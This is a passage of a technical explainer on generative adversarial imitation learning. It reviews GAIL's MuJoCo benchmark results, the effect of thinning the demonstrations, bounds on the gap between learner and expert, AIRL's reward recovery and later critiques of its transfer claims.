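Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small, classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. In HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, a body has to move forward as fast as possible.

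Each task had a true reward function, which the learner never received. Ho and Ermon used it to train the experts with TRPO and to score the learners. For most tasks, they gave the learner between 1 and 25 expert trajectories, each cut to about 50 state-action pairs. Humanoid was harder, and its learners received 80 to 240 trajectories.

GAIL was compared with three baselines. Behavioural cloning trained on 70% of the state-action pairs and stopped when its error on the other 30% stopped falling. *Feature expectation matching* (FEM) and *game-theoretic apprenticeship learning* (GTAL) were both versions of Ho, Gupta and Ermon's earlier method, which relied on hand-chosen features. FEM used Abbeel and Ng's class of weights, and GTAL used Syed and Schapire's. Both got as much practice in the simulator as GAIL.

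The table gives average total rewards (higher is better) for some of the results. A dash marks a score that isn't in Ho and Ermon's results table.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker, 4 | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
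| Reacher, 4 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −11.0 | – | – | −67.2 |
| Reacher, 18 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −4.8 | – | – | −8.3 |

On Hopper, the cloned policy scored barely higher than a random one, while GAIL matched the expert. FEM also matched the expert, so this result is stronger evidence for training in the simulator than for using a neural network discriminator.

The Humanoid results are better evidence for the discriminator. FEM and GTAL reached only about half the expert's score, and tripling the demonstrations to 240 hardly helped, which suggests that the hand-chosen features limited their performance. GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations. Its average score was slightly higher, but by less than the usual variation between episodes. On Ant, FEM and GTAL did worse than choosing actions at random. On the MuJoCo tasks other than Reacher, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the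 expert's performance.

The exception was Reacher, where GAIL with four demonstrations did worse than a random policy, while cloning came fairly close to the expert. Cloning probably did well because a Reacher episode lasts only 50 steps, so errors have little time to compound. Reacher was also the only task with an entropy bonus. Setting λ = 0.001 improved GAIL's score with four demonstrations to −32.4, still far behind cloning. The bonus made the scores worse with 11 demonstrations, but with 18, λ = 0.01 brought GAIL's score to −5.0, almost level with cloning.

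The results for the larger tasks are also less certain than they look. Ho and Ermon repeated training from seven random starting points for the three classic tasks and Reacher. For the other five, the reported spread covers 50 episodes, apparently from a single trained policy, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. For example, cloning on Walker scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but only 1,264 with 18. Seven more demonstrations should not lower the score that much, so chance in a single run probably explains much of the drop.

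The experts were also programs. Ho and Ermon's archived code includes the expert policies, which received the same observations as the learners and followed a fixed rule. Human demonstrators are less consistent, and results from synthetic experts do not always carry over to people.

### How thinning the demonstrations affected the comparison

The 50 pairs in each demonstration were taken at intervals from a longer episode. Kostrikov and colleagues, who copied Ho and Ermon's set-up, kept every 20th step from a random starting point. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the same procedure, which leaves about 50 pairs from a typical expert episode. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that the subsampling was meant to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when the trajectories are complete.

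Keeping only every 20th step of the demonstrations hurts cloning much more than GAIL. A cloned policy has to infer what to do in the 19 missing steps between recorded pairs, and a mistake can lead it to unfamiliar states. GAIL needs only a rough estimate of how often the expert visits each kind of state and what it does there, which the remaining steps still provide. The learner fills in the missing steps through practice.

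Later experiments suggest that the 2016 scores understate what cloning can do on these tasks. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) used Ho and Ermon's expert demonstrations and found that cloning could match the expert with ten trajectories, though usually not with one. In *Rethinking ValueDice* (2022), Li, Xu and colleagues came close to the expert with a single complete trajectory, using cloning plus *weight decay*, a penalty on large network weights that reduces overfitting.

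Li and colleagues attribute this result to MuJoCo's movement tasks being almost deterministic and always starting in nearly the same position. A clone that reproduces the recorded actions will therefore also reproduce the recorded states, so compounding error hardly arises. They note that in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, the worst-case loss from cloning grows in proportion to the episode's length, not its square. They recommend harder benchmarks with random transitions and varied starting states.

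Thinned data is still a reasonable test if real recordings are likely to have gaps, which Li and colleagues say is common in practice. Thinning also reveals differences between newer methods. In Li and colleagues' tests with ten thinned trajectories, Kostrikov and colleagues' method still worked, but ValueDICE, the method from the 2019 paper, failed even though it could practise in the simulator. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that keeping one step in ten lowered its method's average score only from 99 to 96. Even when a method does much better than cloning on thinned data, cloning might still work with the same number of complete recordings.

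### The cost in practice steps

GAIL needed few demonstrations but many steps in the environment. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, training ran for 500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 25 million steps. Humanoid took 1,500 iterations, or 75 million steps. With four Hopper demonstrations, which contain about 200 pairs, the learner took 125,000 steps for every expert pair. A physical robot taking 20 actions a second would need about two weeks of continuous operation for 25 million steps and about six weeks for 75 million.

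Ho and Ermon say that this was comparable to the amount of practice TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. GAIL therefore removes the need to write a reward function, but it doesn't reduce the practice needed to learn from the reward. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) attributes the amount of practice to methods like TRPO, which take small steps and discard each batch of data after one update. Discarding the data keeps the training signal accurate, since old data come from an earlier version of the policy.

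Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up training considerably. Kostrikov and colleagues found that replacing TRPO with PPO reduced the number of steps needed in one example from 25 million to about 10 million. Their own method, which reuses old data, needed about a tenth as much interaction on average.

The number of environment steps needed has since fallen much further. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports about 60,000 steps for Hopper and 90,000 for Humanoid with a method that learns a model of the environment. A method without such a model needed about 210,000 and 220,000. These figures count only the steps needed to reach the best performance, while Ho and Ermon's cover the whole training run. The newer methods also had 64 demonstrations for each task, 16 times as many as GAIL's smallest Hopper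 set, so better algorithms may not explain the whole reduction.

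## What can be proved about how closely the learner matches the expert?

Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to resist compounding error as IRL does. Theorists have since proved part of this. If the learner's occupancy measure is close to the expert's, its return is close too, and the possible loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. This result doesn't establish whether a small set of demonstrations is enough to bring the two occupancy measures that close, or whether training actually does so. Proofs that address these questions need much stronger assumptions.

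### From occupancy measures to returns

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. As before, let p and q be the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures, multiplied by 1 − γ. The expert's return minus the learner's is then

1/(1 − γ) · Σ (p(s,a) − q(s,a)) · r(s,a)

This is largest if the reward is 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 everywhere else. The sum is then the total of the expert's excess shares, which is the *total variation distance* TV(p,q). Therefore

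return gap ≤ TV(p,q)/(1 − γ)

With a distance of 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the learner loses at most 2 out of a possible 100. In the earlier example with the actions "stay" and "leave", γ was 0.9 and the expert's share for staying exceeded the learner's by 0.195, so the bound is 1.95. The learner loses exactly that much if only staying earns reward.

GAIL works with the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, but a standard inequality gives TV ≤ √(2 · JS). *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this inequality to bound GAIL's gap by √(2 · JS)/(1 − γ). To guarantee a gap of at most 2 in the example, the divergence must be no more than 0.0002, and halving that guaranteed gap requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. At a total variation distance of 0.02, even the best possible discriminator would classify only 51% of pairs correctly. A discriminator that does little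 better than chance is therefore weak evidence that the learner's return is close to the expert's.

*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* gives a corresponding bound for cloning of 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the states the expert visits. With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 400, which is uninformative when the maximum return is 100. Guaranteeing a gap of 2 would require ε = 0.0001. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from compounding error. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* gives a three-state environment in which cloning's loss grows this fast.

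The comparison overstates GAIL's advantage, however, because the two distances measure different things. Cloning's ε covers only the choice of action in the expert's states, while the occupancy distance also covers where the learner ends up, so it already includes any compounding of errors. A learner that errs 2% of the time in the expert's states could have an occupancy distance far above 0.02. GAIL's real advantage is that it trains to reduce an estimate of the occupancy distance, which cloning never measures. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* says that its result doesn't make GAIL better overall.

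### How many demonstrations are enough?

For a discriminator of limited flexibility, the same paper bounds the return gap by

C/(1 − γ) · (approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error)

The approximation error is the distance from the demonstrations to the closest policy that the policy network can represent. The estimation error comes from using samples. It shrinks with more data but grows with a more flexible discriminator. The optimisation error is how far training stops short of the closest policy. C is the total weight needed to build the true reward from functions the discriminator can represent. For example, if the reward is 3D₁ − 2D₂, C is at most 5. With C = 5 and γ = 0.99, errors that add up to 0.01 allow a gap of 5 out of 100.

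The theorem assumes that such a combination exists. A more flexible discriminator can lower C but raises the estimation error. In tests on three MuJoCo tasks with three demonstrations each, cloning fell further behind GAIL as the discount factor approached 1. With many demonstrations, cloning was competitive with GAIL.

Rajaraman and colleagues analyzed how the number of demonstrations affects the learner's loss in a simpler setting, with S states, episodes of H steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and N demonstrations. The expert may follow a different rule at each time step. Cloning's expected loss in this setting is at most about SH²/N, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the worst case, no method without a model of the environment can do better, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does.

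The guarantee improves if the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert is deterministic. Rajaraman and colleagues' method, MIMIC-MD, copies the expert in some of the demonstrated states and chooses actions elsewhere so that its visits match the expert's. Its loss is at most about the smaller of H√(S/N) and SH^1.5/N. With S = 100 states, H = 100 steps and N = 10,000 demonstrations, cloning's bound is 100, which is the entire return, while MIMIC-MD's is 10. No method can guarantee a loss below about SH/N, which is 1 here.

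MIMIC-MD is a different algorithm from GAIL. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, analysed a method closer to GAIL that minimises the total variation distance between occupancy measures. Its worst-case loss is about H√(S/N), which grows linearly with the horizon but falls slowly as demonstrations are added. Cloning's loss of SH²/N falls faster and is the smaller of the two once N exceeds SH², which is a million demonstrations in the example.

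These bounds are far too pessimistic to explain how GAIL succeeded with a handful of demonstrations. Xu and colleagues attribute that success to the structure of the tasks. In many movement tasks and Atari games, a wrong action leads to a state with no reward and no way back, such as a fall. For a class of problems modelled on this, they prove a loss of at most about √(S/N), and never more than about 1, however long the episode. The learner can match the expert's later visits only if it avoids the bad state now, so matching them teaches it the right action even in a state that no demonstration contains. If the states are unconnected, later steps give no information about the right action, and the loss grows with H again. The proof covers a deterministic expert and total variation distance, so it helps explain GAIL's results but doesn't apply directly to GAIL.

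### The case for cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that cloning depends much less on the horizon than most theorists thought. A neural network policy normally uses the same weights at every step, so each step of a demonstration provides evidence about the same rule. If the expert's rule could change at every step, its action at step 50 would be no guide to its action at step 51.

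The proof counts the episodes in which the clone disagrees with the expert, rather than the individual steps. If a deterministic expert and a clone start in the same state and face the same random events, they remain in the same state until they first choose different actions. The chance that an episode contains a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so the usual mismatch between training states and test states does not affect the result. The clone loses nothing in an episode without a disagreement, and at most the maximum return, R, in an episode with one. If 2% of episodes contain a disagreement, the average loss is at most 2% of R, however long the episodes are.

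It remains to show that disagreements are rare. Minimising −log π(a|s) over the demonstrations amounts to finding the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most likely. If there are M candidate policies and the expert's is one of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

return gap ≤ 8R · log(2M/δ)/N

With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 14. The bound depends on the horizon H only through R, so it is linear in H if each step can earn a reward of up to 1. If each time step has its own parameters, log M also grows with H and the bound grows as H² again, so it is consistent with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues.

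Foster and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on H/N for every problem, even if it knows the environment and can query the expert. Practice in a simulator therefore can't guarantee an improvement in general, but it may still help on particular tasks. Foster and colleagues acknowledge other work in which access to the environment does help.

The milder bound requires that the expert be deterministic and that the candidates include the expert's policy. If the expert acts randomly, the worst-case loss becomes about H√(log M/N), and any method may need a number of demonstrations proportional to H². If even the best candidate errs on a fraction ε of steps, the standard guarantee includes a term R · H · ε, which reintroduces compounding error. Human demonstrators probably violate both conditions, so the bound is least secure for them.

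Foster and colleagues' experiments met the conditions by design, since each clone had the same network architecture as its expert. On Walker and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards rescaled to remove the effect of episode length, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss. In a task that required closing nested brackets in the right order, the loss did rise with length. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the more complex network needed to represent the expert on longer sequences.

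The table compares the guarantees, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in N, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step.

| Method | Loss at most about | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning (Rajaraman and colleagues) | SH²/N | Finite states; a separate rule for each step |
| Cloning (Foster and colleagues) | H log M/N | Deterministic expert among M candidates; shared parameters |
| Cloning (Foster and colleagues) | H√(log M/N) | Same, but the expert may be random |
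| MIMIC-MD (Rajaraman and colleagues) | Smaller of H√(S/N) and SH^1.5/N | Finite states; known transitions; deterministic expert |
| Total variation matching (Xu and colleagues) | H√(S/N) | Finite states; deterministic expert |
| Total variation matching (Xu and colleagues) | Smaller of 1 and √(S/N) | Same, plus bad states with no way back |

### Does training reach the best policy?

The matching results in the table describe the policy that minimises the distance, but they do not show that GAIL's alternating updates would find it. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (2020) gave what it describes as the first proof of global optimality, with a convergence rate, for GAIL with neural networks. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* notes that proofs of this kind rely on sophisticated assumptions about how the networks approximate functions. *When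 Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (2020) studies whether the guarantee still holds when different policy gradient methods update the policy.

More recent proofs often treat training as a repeated game. If the sequence of rewards does nearly as well as the best fixed reward in hindsight, and the policies respond well to each reward, then the average policy is close to the best one. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who keep adapting can cycle forever, even as their average play approaches using each move a third of the time. So the theorems apply to a learner that picks one of its past policies at random for each episode. Ordinary GAIL keeps the last policy, which may be much worse than the average.

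### Faster rates from regularisation

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two penalties to the game. One is quadratic in the learned reward, and the other is the KL divergence between the learner and a fixed reference policy. If the reference chooses all actions with equal probability, the second penalty is equivalent to GAIL's entropy bonus.

In this regularised game, the gap between learner and expert is provably at most about 1/K + 1/N after K practice episodes with N demonstrations. Without the penalties, comparable bounds usually shrink like 1/√K and 1/√N, so cutting the gap tenfold takes a hundred times as much data instead of ten times. The penalties help because they make the objective curved around its optimum, so a small estimation error adds only about its square to the gap.

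The theorem covers stochastic experts and unknown transitions. It requires a convex set of candidate rewards, penalties of fixed strength, and a class of value functions that can represent every target the algorithm computes. The rewards a neural network can represent by varying its weights do not generally form a convex set.

A small gap in the regularised game does not guarantee a small loss relative to the expert, because the penalties shift the solution. With an entropy term, the expert's policy is not an equilibrium of the game. Weakening the penalties reduces the shift but makes the constants in the bound larger. Zhou and colleagues point out that their rates therefore don't contradict the slower limits for ordinary imitation. The main text contains no experiments, so the practical value of the faster rate is still unclear.

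### Guarantees that depend on randomness

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (ICLR 2026) measures the effect of randomness directly. In each round, its method, MB-AIL, adds one practice episode, updates the reward, and keeps every model of the environment that fits the data almost as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy and model with the highest predicted return.

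If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, achieving a loss of ε takes about σ² · log(number of candidate rewards)/ε² demonstrations, where σ² is the largest variance of the expert's return under any candidate reward. The bound is called "second-order" because it depends on a variance. An expert whose returns have a standard deviation of 0.1 needs roughly a twenty-fifth as many demonstrations as one with a standard deviation of 0.5. The bound doesn't depend on the horizon, apart from logarithmic factors. In a fully deterministic system, the number of demonstrations grows only like 1/ε.

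The number of practice episodes also depends on the variance of returns and on how hard the environment is to model. With few demonstrations, this number matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the candidates include the true reward, the true environment and the optimal policy, and that the program can choose the policy and model jointly by solving that problem exactly. The neural network version only approximates this solution.

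Comparing the result with Foster and colleagues' bound shows when each approach should do better. Cloning has to identify the expert's policy, while adversarial imitation has to identify a reward and can learn about the environment through practice. Adversarial imitation should therefore do better when the reward is simple but the policy is complicated. If there is only one candidate reward, it needs no demonstrations. Cloning should do better when the expert is simple and deterministic but the environment is very random, because it only has to match the expert's actions, not the many different states that can follow them.

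In tests on three MuJoCo tasks with 64 demonstrations and three random seeds, the method came close to the expert on Hopper and Humanoid and reached about 90% of the expert's score on Walker. On Humanoid, it scored 5,816, compared with 5,885 for the expert, 1,614 for GAIL and 343 for behavioral cloning. GAIL had matched a Humanoid expert in 2016 after 75 million steps, so its low score here may be partly due to fewer training steps.

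Another test supports the idea that rewards can be simpler than policies. With full-size networks, the score was 4,170, which matches the Walker result. Halving the width of the reward network lowered the score only to 4,110, but cutting the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units lowered it to 705. However, network width is only a rough measure of the complexity in the theorem.

### Pretraining the policy and the reward together

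In later experiments, starting from a cloned policy did not give the speed-up Ho and Ermon expected, because the policy often got worse as soon as adversarial training began. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute this to the reward. Their bound has separate terms for the initial policy and the initial reward, and cloning reduces only the policy term. Adversarial training can therefore start by optimizing a good policy against a random reward.

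Their method, CoPT-AIL, uses log π(a|s) from the cloned policy as the initial reward. To justify this, they assume that the expert balances reward against entropy optimally, which gives

log πE(a|s) = r(s,a) − V(s) + E[V(s′)]

Here V is the value of a state, including future entropy, and s′ is the next state. Over an episode, each V(s′) cancels the −V(s) of the following step, leaving only the value of the starting state. That value is the same for every policy, so using the log-probability as the reward gives the same differences in return between policies as the true reward.

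For finite states and actions, the theorem gives a better bound than an earlier one for adversarial imitation without pretraining if N is at least CH√(SA)/K. A is the number of actions, and C is now the largest ratio, across states, of the cloned policy's visits to the expert's. With SA = 10,000, H = 100 and K = 1,000, the minimum N is 10 demonstrations if C = 1 and 1,000 if C = 100. If the clone can reach a state the expert never visits, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Compounding error therefore still affects the guarantee, even though the initial reward scores each action separately.

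In experiments on eight simulated control tasks, with three random seeds each, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the earlier adversarial methods it was compared with. One of them, OLLIE, normally uses an additional dataset but had to run without it. When only the policy was pretrained, learning was about as slow as with no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks. Pretraining the reward as well made learning faster and steadier, most clearly when the simulated walker had to stand or walk.

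## Does GAIL recover the expert's reward?

GAIL does not recover the expert's reward. Ho and Ermon designed it to learn only a policy. But its discriminator acts as a reward function throughout training, so people may want to keep it afterwards, either to learn what the expert was trying to achieve or to train another policy.

As derived earlier, once the learner matches the expert exactly, D is ½ and the learned reward is constant on the state-action pairs they visit. Training does not constrain D anywhere else. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives this constant output as the reason the discriminator is unsuitable as a reward.

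Before training reaches that point, D measures how the current learner differs from the expert. In the earlier example of a single choice, B earned a higher reward than A when the learner picked A 90% of the time, even though the expert picks A 80% of the time. Someone who took those rewards to be the expert's would wrongly conclude that the expert prefers B.

### Separating the cost from the policy

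In the same year as GAIL, *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed how a discriminator could contain a cost function that stays the same as the learner changes. The paper starts from maximum entropy IRL, in which the expert follows a trajectory τ with probability e^(−c(τ))/Z. The term c(τ) is the trajectory's total cost, and Z is the sum of e^(−c) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

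For whole trajectories, the best discriminator is still p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)), with p and q now the probabilities of τ under the expert and the learner. An ordinary discriminator has to learn this whole ratio from data. But the learner is a policy whose action probabilities the program can compute, so Finn and colleagues put q in directly and train a network only for the cost:

D(τ) = (e^(−c(τ))/Z) / (e^(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ))

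This D is optimal when e^(−c(τ))/Z = p(τ), whatever q is. In the example, with Z = 1, the best cost is 0.223 for A and 1.609 for B, because e^(−0.223) = 0.8 and e^(−1.609) = 0.2. These costs are the same whether the learner picks A half the time or 90% of the time, although D for A falls from 0.615 to 0.471.

Finn and colleagues then proved that a GAN with this discriminator is equivalent to *guided cost learning*, an existing IRL method that estimates Z from sampled trajectories. The proof has three parts:

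1. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the same sample-based estimate that guided cost learning uses.
2. With that Z, the discriminator's loss has the same gradient with respect to the cost network's weights as the maximum entropy IRL objective. Improving the classifier therefore also fits the cost to the demonstrations.
3. If the policy minimises log(1 − D) − log D, its loss works out as expected cost minus entropy, plus the constant log Z. This is ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned cost, with an entropy bonus.

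GAIL's discriminator has no such structure. Finn and colleagues conclude that its cost function "remains implicit within the discriminator and cannot be recovered".

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The 2016 result was purely theoretical. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, the trajectory-level discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor signal. With 50 demonstrations, it scored 461 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, while GAIL scored 1,359. They therefore applied the same idea to single steps, in a method called *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL):

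D(s,a) = e^(f(s,a)) / (e^(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Averaged over the policy's actions, the −log π(a|s) term is an entropy bonus, so the policy is effectively trained to maximize f plus that bonus.

If imitation succeeds, D is again ½ everywhere, but f is not constant. It equals log πE(a|s), the logarithm of the expert's action probability. CoPT-AIL's initial reward estimates the same quantity, which is the expert's advantage under the entropy-based model. This quantity is a valid reward in the training environment, but part of it depends on where each action leads there. As Kang explains, behaviour may show which action the expert prefers without showing how much of the preference comes from the immediate payoff and how much from what follows.

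*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that for any choice of a number v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function makes the expert's policy optimal and has v as its value function. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the reward function has 100 numbers, but the policy supplies only 80 independent ones because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy therefore leaves 20 numbers undetermined, one for each state.

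### Why the ambiguity matters in a new environment

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward never changes the optimal policy, for any function Φ of the state. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, just as the state values did in the argument for CoPT-AIL. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can speed up learning.

But a shaped reward can fail once the environment changes. Fu and colleagues give an example that amounts to a junction with a good room on the left, which gives a reward of +1, and a bad room on the right, which gives −1. The agent returns to the junction after each visit. With no discounting, shaping with Φ equal to 1 for the good room, −1 for the bad room and 0 for the junction turns this into a reward of +1 for the action "left" and −1 for "right", which produces the same behaviour. If the corridors to the rooms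 are then swapped, the original reward leads the agent right, into the good room, but the shaped reward still leads it left, into the bad room.

AIRL tries to separate the two parts by giving f a fixed form:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is meant to learn the reward and h the shaping. After training, the user keeps g and discards h.

Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered, where the dynamics are the rules that determine the next state. They prove two theorems for a true reward that depends only on the state:

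- If the dynamics are *decomposable* and IRL finds a state-only reward that makes the expert's policy optimal, that reward is disentangled for all dynamics.
- Any reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The dynamics are decomposable if chains of these links connect every state to every other.

The first theorem's proof starts from the fact that the learned reward can differ from the true one only by shaping. Neither reward depends on the action, so the shaping can't either. Fu and colleagues infer that all states reachable in one step from a given state must have the same Φ. The chains extend this to every state, so Φ is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant. The swapped corridors prove the second theorem, because a reward that depends on the action or the next state can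 fail when the dynamics change.

A further result for AIRL is that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the expert's value function plus a constant. This requires deterministic dynamics as well as decomposability. Kang points out that with random transitions, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) varies with the next state, but the advantage it has to match does not. Gleave and Toyer add that the result applies only if training reaches the global optimum, which AIRL does not guarantee.

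The state-only assumption is also restrictive. It excludes the walking robot's energy penalty, because energy use depends on the torques. On HalfCheetah, where the expert scored 1,811, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions but only 892 with a state-only reward.

### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. The state-only version recovered this reward, while the version whose reward could depend on actions learned a shaped advantage. Fu and colleagues then changed the transition probabilities and trained a policy on each learned reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward did as well as one trained on the true reward, while the other did only slightly better than acting at random.

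In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. In the demonstrations it went left around a wall, but in the test maze it had to go right. No method except state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently.

The hardest test disabled and shrank two of Ant's front legs, so that it needed a new gait. The scores are averages over five runs:

| What was transferred to the disabled Ant | Score |
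|---|---|
| True reward, new policy | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward, new policy | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from the trajectory-level method, new policy | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the robot learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its two hind legs. This is impressive for a reward learned from a different body, though the robot scored only about 41% of what it achieved with the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is less informative than it looks because the experiment did not test GAIL's discriminator as a reward. AIRL's policy was trained on the disabled body, while GAIL's was transferred directly from the original one.

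### Later work on AIRL's claims

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes an environment with two states, where the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Since its actions don't affect the reward, an expert with an entropy bonus chooses them at random. The true reward with its sign reversed explains this behaviour equally well.

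This example is also a counterexample to the first AIRL theorem as stated. Both rewards are state-only and the two states are linked, yet the rewards favor opposite behavior in any environment where actions matter. The step about Φ fails when transitions are random, because then only the *average* of Φ over the next states has to be the same for every action. So the theorem also needs deterministic dynamics.

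Demonstrations from a second environment can resolve the ambiguity, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this environment must differ enough from the first. They add an expert in an environment where one action in one state changes the transition probabilities by a small amount, β. Perfect knowledge of both experts' policies would identify the reward up to a constant, but a finite set of demonstrations may not rule out the reversed reward, because both experts are still almost optimal under it, with an error that shrinks with β. In a third environment, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.81 in return. They prove that two sufficiently different environments are enough for transfer to any dynamics, while a single environment is enough only for small changes.

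Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend AIRL in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They agree that decomposability is not sufficient, and propose the condition that P − I has rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. But the two-state environment above also meets this condition, with a rank of 1, so it can't be sufficient either. P averages over the expert's actions, which discards the comparison between actions that the reward has to be inferred from.

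Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large environments almost always meet the rank condition, and so attribute poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm. Their proof models the transition probabilities as random, with nearly every state able to lead to every other. This model fits robotics poorly, because a robot's joints cannot jump between arbitrary positions in one step. Even when the rank condition holds, it doesn't guarantee transfer.

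The experiments in these two papers are more useful than the theory. They compare PPO, which trains only on fresh data, with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), which reuses old data and adds its own entropy bonus. Using SAC inside AIRL improved imitation, but the resulting rewards transferred poorly. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five transfers tested, including an Ant with legs twice as long. One paper attributes the poor rewards to SAC's entropy bonus, and the other to the extra variance from reusing old data.

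### Reusing or inspecting a frozen discriminator

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested GAIL's learned reward in new environments. They used small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and 100 expert trajectories. GAIL, behavioral cloning and one IRL baseline learned from a single environment. Villin and colleagues' own method selected the one of ten environments expected to reveal most about the reward. They then trained a new policy on each learned reward in each of 1,000 unseen environments, while the cloned policy ran unchanged.

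The table shows the worst loss relative to the expert, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly varied" sets, the training environments all differed from one another about equally. In the "unevenly varied" sets, some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice of environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
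| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

GAIL's reward did worst in both cases, and in the second its loss was nearly five times that of running the cloned policy. The active method had the advantage of access to several environments, but cloning and the IRL baseline did not. The environments were tiny and the scores were worst-case, so the size of the gap may not carry over to robots.

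A new policy trained against the fixed discriminator is likely to do poorly even in the original environment. During GAIL training, the discriminator only has to separate the expert from the current learner, and it is updated whenever the learner changes. A new policy starts with behaviour that the discriminator may not have been trained on for hundreds of iterations. If that policy finds a state that scores highly by accident, no further update will lower the score. Fu and colleagues report a similar problem in AIRL, where rewards from the end of training overfit the latest policy's data and are hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce the effect, they also trained the discriminator on data from the previous 20 iterations.

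For safety, this means a person can't tell what goal a GAIL policy has learned by inspecting its discriminator. For example, the walking robot might have learned to move forwards, or to approach the wall it faced in every demonstration. If it imitates the expert successfully, the discriminator gives about the same score to everything it did in training, so the scores don't show which goal it learned. The scores for a robot with the wall behind it are extrapolations that were never tested in training. The final scores also don't explain how the policy came to behave as it does, because its reward changed at every iteration. AIRL's g is easier to inspect, but treating it as the expert's goal requires assumptions about the reward and the environment that can't be confirmed from the demonstrations alone.

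## Why is training unstable, and what steadies it?

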